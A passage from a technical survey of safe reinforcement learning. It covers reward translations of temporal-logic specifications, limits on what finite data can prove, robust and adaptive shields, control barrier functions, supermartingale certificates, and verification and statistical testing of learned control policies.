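| Dangerous narrow passage | Shrink the permitted region | 30% | 75% |
| Long route | Add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| Some starting points are hopeless | Restrict the start | 40% | 80% |

Ambadkar and colleagues designed each of these tests around a single problem. In a more realistic test, a program placed the walls and regions of a 100-room building at random. Refinement raised the success rate from about 20 to about 60 per cent, a large gain but still far below the researchers' target of 99 per cent. It also increased the computing time from about 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec also depends on the learning algorithm it assists. With an algorithm that spread its effort over all edges at once, some subtasks had no successful runs for AutoSpec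 to use.

### What the translation guarantees

If the MDP is finite, the automaton is suitable and the discount factors are close enough to 1, the policy with the highest return is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula. Q-learning converges to it if the agent keeps trying every action and the learning rate falls in the right way. Hahn and colleagues checked their translation on 21 models with 3 to 122 states. Because they had the full models, they could use a model checker to calculate the true maximum probability, and it confirmed the learner's result each time.

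The guarantee applies to the optimal policy, which an agent in training has not reached. During training, a policy may have any probability of violating the formula, and the agent's value estimates do not bound that probability. With neural networks, even long training may end far from the optimum, as in the two failed runs out of five. The convergence proof of Manganaris and colleagues requires a finite MDP, so it does not cover their own robots. Tests can provide statistical evidence about the finished policy, but only for requirements that can be decided from a finite run. For the endless loop, Manganaris and colleagues counted a test as a success if the robot completed at least one loop in 1,000 steps without a violation, which is much less than the formula requires.

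The translation does not keep the agent safe during exploration either. A violation sends the automaton to a state from which it can never accept, so the agent earns no further reward in that episode. The agent has to experience a violation before it can learn to avoid one. The robot with the baby began training with entirely random moves, which would be dangerous outside a simulator. A designer can use a shield to enforce the safety part of the formula during training and use the automaton's reward to teach the rest.

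Hand-made rewards have the same two weaknesses and a third. If an agent with a hand-made reward behaves badly after long training, the cause may be poor learning or a reward whose best policy is wrong, as with the simulated bicycle that circled its starting point. More training fixes poor learning but makes the agent better at exploiting a wrong reward. With a faithful translation, more training brings the agent closer to satisfying the formula, and the designer can look for errors in the formula, its labels and the discount factors instead of in hand-tuned numbers.

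## What can be guaranteed when the dynamics must be learned

A reward translated faithfully from a formula leads to the right policy after unlimited training, and a limited-risk shield enforces its risk limit if its transition probabilities are exact. Most designers have only a finite number of observed transitions, and what they can prove from these depends on the specification and on what they knew beforehand.

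### What finite data cannot prove

The usual standard for learning from finite data is the PAC guarantee. The designer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples it needs must be bounded by a polynomial that depends only on 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

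*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a fixed number of steps H after which every run has either satisfied or violated it for good. "No crash in the first 100 steps" and "reach the target within 30 steps" are finitary, but G ¬crash and F goal, which have no time limit, are not.

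The proof compares two environments that differ in one rare event. In both, a robot stands in front of a red button and a blue button. In environment A, each press of the red button takes the robot to its goal with probability p, and each press of the blue button drops it into a pit with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. In environment B the buttons are swapped. Pressing one button repeatedly therefore satisfies the formula F goal with probability 1, while pressing the other repeatedly violates it with probability 1.

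Until a press has had an effect, the robot's data look the same in both environments. A policy that reaches the goal with probability x in A reaches it with probability 1 − x in B, so for ε below one half no policy is good enough in both. Without further data, the learner therefore fails at least half the time in one of them. After N presses, the probability that nothing has happened yet is (1 − p)ᴺ. The learner's failure probability in that environment is thus at least (1 − p)ᴺ/2, and keeping it at or below δ requires

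N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, this is 2,302 presses when p = 0.001 and 2.3 million when p = 0.000001. The designer does not know p and cannot infer it from the number of states, so no number of presses is enough for every environment of this size.

The proof for G ¬pit uses the same two environments. For the general case, Yang and colleagues show that every non-finitary formula has a run that repeats a loop forever, where leaving the loop in a certain way, however late, would change whether the run satisfies the formula. They build the pair of environments around that loop. A simulator that can start in any state does not help, because the theorem also covers algorithms that may sample any action in any state.

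They also tested several published algorithms, including the reward translations of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues. In the two-button environment, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000, and estimated how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best. For every p, this frequency rose from 0 to 1 as the samples increased, but the smaller p was, the more samples it took to reach 0.9. A user who does not know p therefore cannot tell how many samples are enough.

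### Ways round the theorem

One way to get a guarantee is to assume a minimum transition probability. If the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then 2,995 presses of a button have at least a 95 per cent chance of producing any given possible outcome at least once. Brázdil and colleagues based an algorithm on this assumption in 2014. The designer has to get the minimum from knowledge of the machine, because a rarer transition may not have appeared in the data yet.

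Perez and colleagues add a different parameter, the recurrence time. Under a fixed policy, a run on a finite MDP eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in that set. The ε-recurrence time T is the number of steps a run needs to visit every state of such a set twice with probability at least 1 − ε. For an MDP, T is the largest value over all policies that choose one fixed action in each state of the product. In the two-button environments, T is about 3/p for ε = 0.05, so it grows as the decisive event becomes rarer.

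Their algorithm needs T but not the graph of possible transitions. It works as follows:

1. Count how often the agent has tried each action in each state. Until a count reaches a threshold k, assume that the action leads to certain success.
2. Compute the best policy for this optimistic model and follow it for T steps from the start.
3. Update the counts and repeat, until the policy can no longer reach an insufficiently tested action within T steps.

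The resulting policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The threshold k and the bound on the time spent following clearly worse policies are both polynomial in T and the other parameters.

The numbers can still be very large. In one test, a robot had to keep visiting two cells of a small grid with a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, T was 19, ε was 0.05 and δ was 0.1. To guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the best, the formula for k requires about 71 million tries of each action in each state. Every policy that Perez and colleagues observed at this setting was optimal, and in a second test a much smaller k usually sufficed, so the bound is loose. They also give an upper bound on T for designers who know only the minimum transition probability. For this grid, where the minimum is 0.2, that bound is about 22 billion steps instead of 19. The algorithm offers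 no protection during training, because its optimism makes the agent try dangerous actions until it knows them well.

Another option is to accept whatever error bound the data support. According to Yang and colleagues, an algorithm by Ashok and colleagues (2019) runs for a given time and returns a policy with a proven error bound ε. That bound can be 1, which guarantees nothing about the policy.

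The designer can also change the objective. Adding a deadline makes a formula finitary and therefore learnable. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that discounting also works. They call an objective uniformly continuous if, for every ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. A learner can then stop each run after H steps and solve a finite-horizon problem, for which PAC algorithms exist. If a program can compute the objective to any desired accuracy, it can also compute H. An LTL formula gives each run a score of 0 or 1, so it is uniformly continuous only if it is finitary. Reward machines and the two-discount reward of Bozkurt and colleagues both satisfy the condition. Uniform continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary,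 and the 2023 definition of learnability requires the number of samples to be finite, but not polynomial.

However, the guarantee then covers the discounted return, not the formula. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the robot can earn a total return of 1 once it reaches the goal, and p is one in a million. Pressing the correct button forever has an expected return of about 0.0001. A policy that always presses the wrong button is therefore within about 0.0001 of the best return, yet it never reaches the goal. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this problem but slows learning.

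### From samples to a worst-case model

Proving that a policy is safe requires less than proving that it is near-optimal. The designer only needs a policy whose risk is below a limit, and upper bounds on the dangerous probabilities are enough to show this. A robust MDP represents such bounds by giving each state and action a set of possible transition distributions instead of a single one. In an interval MDP, an interval for each transition probability defines these sets.

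Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute the intervals with the Clopper–Pearson method. Suppose an action led to a crash n times in N tries, and let τ be the permitted error. The upper end of the interval is the crash probability at which the chance of n or fewer crashes would be τ/2. The lower end is the crash probability at which the chance of n or more crashes would be τ/2. The interval contains the true probability with confidence at least 1 − τ, however small N is.

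If the action never led to a crash in 1,000 tries, the upper end p of the interval solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.025 for τ = 0.05, so p is about 0.0037. For a robot that takes this action 1,000 times per mission, the data then do not rule out a 97.5 per cent chance of a crash during the mission. They therefore give only a weak guarantee for a mission of 1,000 steps, and none for unlimited time.

No amount of data proves that a transition is impossible, so the designer must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. With a minimum of 0.01 and τ = 0.05, an action that led to the same next state in all 368 tries has no other outcome, because the lower end of that state's interval is above 0.99, which leaves less than 0.01 for any other state.

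A model with ψ transitions has an interval for each, and their chances of error add up, so all the intervals are correct together with confidence at least 1 − ψτ. A grid of 225 cells with five actions and an unknown graph has 225² × 5 = 253,125 potential transitions, so an overall confidence of 95 per cent requires τ to be about 0.0000002. Such a small τ widens the intervals less than one might expect. After 1,000 tries, the upper end of the interval for an event that never occurred rises from 0.37 to 1.6 per cent.

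The program then computes the least risk under worst-case probabilities. It starts with an ordinary value-iteration update and adds a maximum over the set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions:

β(s) ← min over a of max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · β(s′)

As before, β is 1 in unsafe states. The program finds the maximum by shifting as much probability as the intervals allow to the riskiest next states.

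The slippery ramp from the earlier example shows the effect. It leads to the yard with probability 0.8, to the hall with probability 0.15 and to a crash with probability 0.05. If the stairs are closed, the risk is c/(c + h), where c and h are the probabilities of the crash and the hall, so the true risk is 0.25. Suppose the samples show exactly these proportions. In the worst case, c is the highest value in its interval, h is the lowest value in its interval, and the yard receives the remaining probability.

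| Samples of the ramp | Crash at most | Hall at least | Risk at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.113 | 0.087 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.128 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.054 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.26 |

Each of the two limits is wrong with probability at most 0.025, so the bound on the risk holds with 95 per cent confidence. If the specification allows a risk of 0.3, the ramp is acceptable, but 1,000 samples are not enough to show it. The method is even more conservative in larger models, because it assumes that every estimate is wrong in the unfavourable direction at once.

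### A robust shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine this worst-case model with the risk-budget shield. The agent still assigns a risk budget to each possible next state, but now the average of these budgets must stay within the current budget under every distribution in the set. The shield can also work on an abstraction.

Their soundness theorem makes one statistical assumption, that the true transition probabilities lie in the learned sets. If they do, every policy that the shield accepts violates the safety formula with probability at most p in the real MDP. A designer who has 95 per cent confidence in the sets can therefore have the same confidence in this limit. The guarantee holds throughout reinforcement learning, including the first step, but does not cover the sampling done beforehand.

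A second theorem limits the loss of reward, and the main idea is simple. Take the best policy whose true risk is at most p. Let η be the largest error in the learned distributions, and H the expected number of steps until a run has either violated the formula or can no longer do so. In the worst model that the data permit, this policy's risk may exceed p by up to ηH, so the shield may reject it. Now suppose that some cautious policy stays below p by a margin κ in every permitted model. The agent can choose at random, before it starts, to follow the cautious policy with probability r and the best policy otherwise. The mixture is acceptable if (1 − r)·ηH = r·κ, which gives

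r = ηH/(κ + ηH)

If total returns lie between −B and B, the mixture loses at most 2Br, plus a further term if β is not exact. The theorem also requires that the learned model have the right graph and that each history of the abstraction correspond to only one history of the full environment.

As the data increase, η and the loss both approach 0, but the bound is weak for realistic amounts of data. For example, with H = 100, κ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, r is one half and the permitted loss is B. Reducing r to 1 per cent requires η = 0.00001, and estimating a probability near one half to that precision takes about ten billion samples. The theorem therefore establishes that the shield becomes minimally restrictive in the limit, but experiments are needed to measure how restrictive it is with finite data.

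The experiments used three environments, each in two variants. In the first, a media player fills its buffer at a slow or a fast rate and may use the fast rate at most 50 times in 100 steps. The other variant replaces this count with a danger level that changes at random. The second environment is a 15×15 grid with bombs. In one variant, the robot may step on a bomb if it then reaches a medic within ten steps and stays for another step. The third is Pacman, with and without slippery moves. Its abstraction leaves out the coins and has 4,624 states.

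Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action from a simulator and set the overall confidence to 95 per cent. They compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, one treated the observed frequencies as exact, and two were robust. One robust shield received the graph, and the other received only a minimum transition probability.

With few samples, a robust shield sometimes did not exist. In slippery Pacman, the intervals were at first so wide that the program could not certify any policy. Whenever a robust shield existed, the measured safety met the threshold. The shield built from observed frequencies often missed the threshold at small and moderate sample sizes, although its agents tended to earn good rewards. With more data, the robust shields became less restrictive, and their agents' rewards approached those of agents using the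 shield built from the true probabilities.

The experiments include too few test episodes to confirm the guarantee. Each safety figure is an average over three training runs, with 15 test episodes per run. Even if all 45 episodes were safe, the results would be compatible with a violation probability of up to 6.4 per cent, and the limit for ordinary Pacman was 5 per cent. The case for the robust shields therefore depends on the theorem. The experiments show that relying on observed frequencies can lead to clear violations, and that robust shields can be useful with thousands of samples per action instead of billions.

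### Why the first step cannot be safe without prior knowledge

This design relies on a simulator to make sampling harmless. Sampling every action in every state of the bomb grid 20,000 times takes up to 22.5 million samples, and many of them end on a bomb. Records from earlier operation can replace the simulator, but they cover only what earlier operators did. For an action that nobody has tried, the interval runs from 0 to 1, and a robust shield will usually block it.

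Safe exploration cannot always be guaranteed when the system is unknown. Suppose a robot must choose between two unmarked doors, one of which opens onto a stairwell. Whatever rule the robot follows, its first choice leads to a fall with probability at least one half in at least one arrangement of the doors. If it can also stand still and knows that this is safe, it can avoid the fall, but it will learn nothing about the doors.

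Allowing a small risk does not remove the difficulty. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an action's crash risk is below 1 per cent, the robot must try it 299 times without a crash. If the risk is really 10 per cent, the first crash will come, on average, on the tenth try. A guarantee from the first step therefore needs outside knowledge, such as a fallback known to be safe, limits on what each action can do, or data gathered elsewhere.

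### Shields that change during training

Several methods start with partial knowledge and relax their restrictions as the agent learns. In *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020), the agent begins with a possibly wrong belief about the effects of its actions and can see which nearby states are unsafe. It uses both to estimate the risk of each action over the next few steps. In an unfamiliar state, it looks as far ahead as it can see and takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. As it becomes familiar with the state, it considers more actions and looks fewer steps ahead.

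In one test, a robot had to cross a narrow bridge on a slippery grid. It started with a model in which every move succeeded, although 15 per cent of moves actually went in a random direction. Over 500 training episodes it never entered an unsafe state, while an agent without this protection did so in 36.48 per cent of episodes. In Pacman, the method reduced the share of failed episodes from 52.69 to 10.77 per cent. Hasanbeig and colleagues prove that learning converges in the limit, but they do not prove a bound on violations before then, and the Pacman result shows that violations can remain frequent.

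The shield of Brorholt and colleagues, which puts a fixed limit on the risk of each action, needs only the graph of possible transitions in advance. During training, it is recomputed from interval estimates every 1,000 episodes. If the computation assumes the worst case within each interval, the shield blocks actions the agent has hardly tried along with those that have proved dangerous, so the agent never collects the data that would clear the harmless ones. One remedy is to assume the best case instead. Brorholt and colleagues' default is to let the agent take a random action without the shield 5 per cent of the time, which produces the missing data but gives up any strict guarantee during training.

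Each experiment was repeated 100 times. The default limit on risk was 5 per cent over the next 100 steps. In four of the five environments, the final policies violated the specification in 0 to 4.5 per cent of episodes. In one of these, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the violation rate was 3.9 per cent, against 99.2 per cent for an agent without a shield. In the fifth environment, where an aircraft must avoid another, the rate was 8.3 per cent. There the agent had found a mediocre route early on. The shield had more data about this route than about any other, rated it relatively safe, and kept the agent on it. More frequent updates raised the violation rate, from 7 per cent with a new shield every 2,000 episodes to 12.9 per cent with one every 250.

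*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) addresses environments whose hidden properties vary. A model trained on earlier data infers the current dynamics, and the shield adds a safety margin to the model's predictions. It calculates the margin by conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to estimate how large the next one may be. Under assumptions about the form of the cost function, the paper relates the average rate of safety costs to the size of the prediction errors. It reports fewer violations than competing methods in conditions unlike the training data, but only in simulation.

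Recovery-based shields use a second policy that is trained to take over in dangerous situations. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains one policy for the task and a backup policy solely to avoid violations. The shield allows the task policy's action if the risk of taking it and then switching to the backup is below a limit for that step. Otherwise the backup acts. If the limits for all steps add up to at most ε, and the backup's own risk from the start is below ε, the total risk is at most ε whatever the task policy proposes.

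This proof requires the shield to judge the risks correctly, and what Goodall and Belardinelli can prove about that depends on what the designer knows:

| Source of the risk estimates | When the safety guarantee applies |
|---|---|
| Known transition probabilities | From the first step |
| Probabilities estimated from visits | With a chosen confidence, once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough |
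| Values learned without a model | Only in the limit of training |

The last two cases also assume that if an action's risk is too high, this becomes apparent within a fixed number of steps H. "Often enough" means on the order of (H/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ) visits, where ε′ is smaller than the limit for a single step. Spreading a total risk of 5 per cent evenly over 100 steps leaves 0.0005 per step. With H = 10 and 100 states, the formula gives around 40 billion visits to each pair of state and action, before multiplying by the logarithm and an unstated constant. The agent has no proven protection until it has made these visits.

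The measured results are much better than this bound suggests. Over ten training runs per environment, the shields with learned estimates met the required safety level in almost all cases, and most of the shortfalls were in larger state spaces. Goodall and Belardinelli also compared their shield with the risk-budget shield in four environments, using known probabilities. Their shield led to higher rewards in all four, for example 26.3 against 19.0 on a grid with bombs. They attribute this to the risk budgets, which make learning harder for the agent that uses them.

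A neural-network version for the Atari game Seaquest uses a learned model to simulate what would happen if the backup took over. It earned more reward than the competing methods, with a low rate of violations. The tabular guarantees carry over only if the learned model is accurate enough, and counting visits cannot establish this when the inputs are screen images that may never repeat.

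## Certificates and safety filters for continuous systems

The shields in the earlier sections mostly work from a finite list of states. A car's position and speed are real numbers, so no such list exists, and its policy may be a neural network that maps them to a steering angle and a braking force. A designer can divide the state space into cells and treat each cell as one state, as long as this abstraction allows everything the car can do from any point in the cell. But this soon leads to state explosion. If each variable is divided into 100 intervals, the 12 variables that describe a drone's motion give 10²⁴ cells.

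Control engineers therefore use two other tools. One is a certificate, a function over states that satisfies checkable conditions implying that a policy meets its specification. The other is a computed set that contains every state the system could reach. Either can be the basis for a safety filter, the continuous-system counterpart of a shield.

### Barrier functions

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a train that must stop before a point e on the track. The train is at position x and has speed v. It can brake at up to B and accelerate at up to A, and its controller chooses a new acceleration every T seconds. The calculations below use A = B = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s.

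A control barrier function h gives each state s a number. Every state with h(s) ≥ 0 must be safe, and in every such state at least one available action must lead to a next state s⁺ with

h(s⁺) ≥ (1 − α) · h(s)

where the designer chooses α above 0 and at most 1. If h(s) is not negative, the right side is not negative either, so h(s⁺) ≥ 0. By induction, a filter that allows only such actions keeps the system safe forever. The number α limits how much of the safety margin one step may use up. With α = 0.1, each step may use at most a tenth.

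The remaining distance e − x is not a barrier function. If the train is 5 metres from e and moves at 10 metres per second, the distance is positive but no action stops the train in time. Subtracting the stopping distance solves this problem:

h = e − x − v²/(2B)

Under full braking, each metre of travel shortens both the remaining distance and the stopping distance by one metre. So h stays the same, and the train always has an action that satisfies the condition.

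Suppose the train is 60 metres from e and moves at 10 metres per second. It needs 50 metres to stop, so h = 10. The learner now commands an acceleration of 1. A second later the train would have 49.5 metres left and a speed of 11, which takes 60.5 metres to stop, so h would be −11. The filter replaces the command with the closest one that satisfies the condition. An acceleration of u leads to

h(s⁺) = 60 − (10 + u/2) − (10 + u)²/2

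and the result depends on α:

| α | h after one second must be at least | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −0.49 |
| 0.1 | 9 | −0.90 |

With α = 1, the filter intervenes as late as possible. It lets the train roll for a second, and then the margin is gone and only full braking is safe. A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier and preserve more of the margin. If the learner had commanded −0.95, the filter would not have changed the command in any of the three cases.

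In continuous time, the condition limits the rate at which h may fall. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, state it for systems of the form ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)u, in which the action enters linearly. With a constant α, the condition is

∇h(s) · f(s) + ∇h(s) · g(s)u + α · h(s) ≥ 0

where ∇h is the gradient of h. For the train, this becomes −v(1 + u/B) + αh ≥ 0. The condition is linear in u, so finding the closest permitted command is a quadratic programme, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly at every control step.

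*Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019) combines such a programme with a temporal-logic task. The automaton for the task supplies the learner's reward, the next goal and the set of states that are currently safe. The programme also requires a control Lyapunov function to decrease as the robot approaches the goal. It may relax this requirement, with a large penalty, but may never relax the barrier condition, so safety takes priority when the two conflict. Li and Belta assume that the robot's dynamics are known, although its environment may not be.

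### Reachable sets and projection

While the system runs, a filter can compute which states may come next, instead of relying on a barrier function, which must be found beforehand. The reachable set for a given time contains every state the system could be in at that time, for all disturbances and measurement errors within stated limits. Its exact shape is usually too complicated to compute, so programs use a simpler set, such as a box, that is guaranteed to contain it. If this simpler set contains no unsafe states, neither does the reachable set.

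Like the discrete shields that look ahead, the filter must ensure safety beyond the next few seconds, so it checks a plan that ends in a permanently safe state. For the train, the filter allows a command if the train can follow it for one second and then brake to a standstill with no reachable position beyond e.

Suppose the train's speed sensor can be wrong by 0.1 metres per second and the brakes deliver at least 90 per cent of the braking commanded. The train may then be moving at 10.1 metres per second, and full braking may slow it by only 0.9 metres per second squared. It can need 10.1²/1.8 = 56.7 metres to stop, so full braking is safe if it starts immediately at a distance of 60 metres. Rolling for a second first could take the train 66.8 metres, which is too far. The highest permitted command is −0.66, compared with 0 for exact measurements and perfect brakes.

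The safe commands now run from −1 to −0.66. If the learner commands 1, a filter can respond in three ways:

- Projection chooses the nearest safe command, −0.66.
- Replacement works like a post-shield with a fixed fallback, such as full braking at −1.
- Masking works like a pre-shield, for example by rescaling the learner's range from −1 to 1 onto the safe interval. The command 1 then becomes −0.66, and 0 becomes −0.83.

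Replacement is the simplest because it needs only a test of the proposed command and one fallback. Projection and masking need a description of the whole safe set, which can have a complicated shape when the system has several controls. Masking by rescaling also alters safe commands. Projection changes the learner's behaviour least, but it turns every command between −0.66 and 1 into the same action, so the learner cannot tell from the outcomes which of these commands is better.

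### Certificates for random dynamics

These methods need a limit on every disturbance. If gusts of wind follow a normal distribution, a gust of any strength is possible, and the reachable set may include every state. No action is then guaranteed to be safe, but a certificate can still bound the probability of an accident.

For a fixed policy, a supermartingale certificate for a 1 per cent risk is a function V over states with four properties:

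1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every state where a run can start.
3. V is at least 100 in every unsafe state.
4. In every state where V is below 100, the expected value of V after the next step is at most its current value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 1 per cent. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with 1 euro, never goes into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100 euros. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 100 euros would have an expected wealth above 1 euro, but such games can't raise expected wealth above the starting amount.

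The proof tracks V along a run and freezes its value when it first reaches 100. The fourth property implies that the expected frozen value after n steps is at most 1. The first property implies that this expected value is at least 100 times the probability that V reaches 100 within n steps. That probability is therefore at most 1/100 for every n, so the bound also holds for unlimited time. For a finite MDP, V/100, capped at 1, is the inductive upper bound β from the section on known models, except that it uses the policy's action instead of the best one.

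For example, a drone hovers near a wall. In each second it drifts 1 metre away from the wall with probability 0.6 and 1 metre towards it with probability 0.4. Let d be its distance from the wall and

V(d) = 100 · (2/3)ᵈ

A step away from the wall multiplies V by 2/3 and a step towards it multiplies V by 3/2. The expected factor is 0.6 · 2/3 + 0.4 · 3/2 = 1, so V does not increase on average. At the wall V is 100, and at 12 metres it is 0.77. A drone that starts at least 12 metres away therefore hits the wall with probability at most 0.77 per cent, however long it flies.

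*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to policies that must also reach a target. For a required success probability p, the threshold is 1/(1 − p), which is 100 for p = 0.99. V must fall by at least some ε > 0 per step on average until the run reaches the target. Since V starts at no more than 1 and cannot become negative, the expected time until the run reaches the target or the threshold is at most 1/ε steps. The threshold would be infinite for p = 1, so the method cannot certify that a system with unsafe states avoids them with probability 1.

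### Training a policy together with its certificate

For most systems nobody can write down V by hand. Žikelić and colleagues train one neural network as the policy and another as the certificate, and a verifier checks the result:

1. PPO trains a first policy with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in unsafe states.
2. The learner adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the certificate's conditions at a finite set of points.
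3. The verifier checks whether the conditions hold in the whole state space. If they do, the policy has its guarantee.
4. If a check fails, the verifier returns the points where it failed. The learner adds them to its set and trains both networks again, and the verifier uses a finer grid in the next round.

In step 3 the verifier can extend its results from finitely many grid points to infinitely many states because the certificate, the policy and the dynamics have bounded slopes. Let L_V, L_π and L_f be the respective bounds, and suppose that every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. Moving from the grid point to the state changes V by at most L_V · τ. It also changes the action by at most L_π · τ, the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π) · τ, and the value of V at the next state by at most L_V · L_f(1 + L_π) · τ. If, at every grid point, V falls on average by more than the sum of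 the two bounds on the change in V, then it falls on average at every state.

The verifier uses interval arithmetic to check the conditions on start states and unsafe states. It feeds a whole cell into the network as a range of inputs and computes a range that contains all possible outputs.

Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three small simulated tasks, with a three-hour limit for each. The highest success probabilities they proved were 93.3 per cent for a linear system with two variables, 92.1 per cent for an inverted pendulum and 90.4 per cent for a collision-avoidance task. An earlier type of certificate, which they adapted for comparison, proved 83.4 and 47.9 per cent on the first two tasks and failed on the third. These figures are lower bounds, so the policies may succeed more often, but the proofs would not meet a 99 per cent requirement.

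The second experiment started from badly trained policies. With the policy fixed, the method found no certificate for any of the three tasks. When it could also change the policy, it proved 96.7 per cent for the linear system and 80.9 per cent for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. Counterexamples can therefore repair a policy, but the method needs a decent initial policy.

*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends neural certificates to continuous-time systems, including an inverted pendulum with random disturbances and a neural controller.

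### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning already estimates a value function, which gives the expected return from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, under suitable rewards, the value function contains a certificate.

Their result covers every LTL formula, because each one translates into an automaton with a list of pairs (A, B) of state sets. A run satisfies the formula if, for every pair where it visits A infinitely often, it also visits B infinitely often. For "every request gets a response", A can be the states with an open request and B the states in which the robot responds.

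The certificate for a pair (A, B) is a non-negative function W. On average, W must fall by at least some ε in states of A outside B and must not rise in states outside both sets. It may rise freely in B. Since W cannot fall below 0, with probability 1 a run that keeps visiting A also keeps returning to B.

Abate and colleagues give a reward of 1 in B and in states from which the policy will never visit A or B again, and 0 everywhere else. In a state s without a reward, the value function U satisfies

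U(s) = γ · E[U(s′)]

so the expected next value is U(s)/γ, which is higher than U(s). The value thus rises on average until the agent reaches a rewarded state, and W = 1/(1 − γ) − U falls. This works if the policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 and if the expected time from A to a rewarded state has an upper bound. A second reward design needs only the specification, whereas this one requires knowing which states the policy will never leave.

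The theorems cover continuous systems, but the experiments used a finite grid world in which Abate and colleagues could calculate the value functions exactly. A neural network only approximates the value function, and the margin for error is small. With γ = 0.99 and an expected time of at most 100 steps, the theorem guarantees an average fall in W of only 0.0037 per step, while W can be as large as 100. A verifier would still have to check a learned value function before anyone could rely on it.

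### How the cost of verification grows

Checking a neural certificate usually takes much more computation than evaluating it. Vertovec and colleagues studied this problem for barrier functions in continuous time. Their program divides the state space into small regions, which are triangles when there are two variables. In each region, it bounds the network, its gradient and the dynamics above and below with linear functions. If the barrier condition holds for these bounds, it holds for the network in that region. If the bounds prove a violation, the function is not a valid barrier function. Otherwise, the program splits the region along its longest edge and repeats the check on each part.

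Six networks were verified on an ordinary desktop computer with an older graphics card, for systems with two to four state variables. The fastest check took 1.7 seconds and examined 1,432 regions, and the slowest took 36 minutes and examined about 3 million. Both of these networks had two hidden layers of 64 units, so network size does not explain the difference. A larger network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds.

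Vertovec and colleagues also ran dReal, a solver that works with the exact non-linear formulas, on four of the networks. It took 635 and 1,820 seconds on two networks that the new method verified in 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, and it timed out on the other two. ReLU networks are linear on each of many pieces of the state space, so a program can instead list the pieces and check each one. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) finds that listing the pieces takes most of the computing time, and that this time grows with the number of pieces.

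Better methods reduce the number of regions, but the number of variables still limits these methods. Halving a region's width in every dimension produces 4 parts with two variables, 16 with four and 4,096 with twelve.

### Statistical model checking

Testing a finished policy in a simulator avoids this growth, because the number of runs needed does not depend on the number of variables. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) built a training method around such tests. They guarantee, with confidence at least 1 − δ, that the probability of a scenario in which the policy violates its specification is at most ε. A scenario is a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. They set both ε and δ to 1 per cent in their experiments.

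By the earlier calculation for crash-free test runs, 459 runs without a violation are enough for one finished policy. Curcio and colleagues test several policies in turn, which raises the chance of accepting a bad one. But they require well over 1,000 successful runs in a row, and a policy with a failure probability above 1 per cent passes 1,000 runs with probability below 0.00005. Even with 200 attempts, the total chance of accepting such a policy would stay below 1 per cent.

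The training loop resembles the one for certificates, but uses random tests instead of a proof. An evolutionary algorithm makes small random changes to the policy network, simulates the results on a set of scenarios and adjusts the network toward the changes that scored better. Statistical model checking then tests the policy on new scenarios. Any scenario that leads to a violation is added to the set, and training continues.

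The systems were much larger than those in the certificate experiments. One was Humanoid, a simulated human body that must walk without falling. Its policy passed the test with a total reward of at least 12,240 per run. The best average that Curcio and colleagues found in recent work by others was 11,888. On Ant, a four-legged robot, their verified reward was 6,505, well below the best published average of 10,133.

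They also tested 25 published policies for four simulated robots and checked only whether the robots stayed out of unsafe states. Six passed, none of them for Humanoid. But a failed test does not show that a policy's risk is above 1 per cent, because one violation is enough to fail. A policy with a risk of 0.1 per cent would have a 63 per cent chance of failing a test of 1,000 runs.

Six further tasks rewarded speed but set a speed limit. The new policies had no violations. Eight algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning, which were designed to limit violations, not to eliminate them, had violations in 46 of the 48 combinations of algorithm and task. In the other two, the constrained algorithm earned slightly more reward than the new policy.

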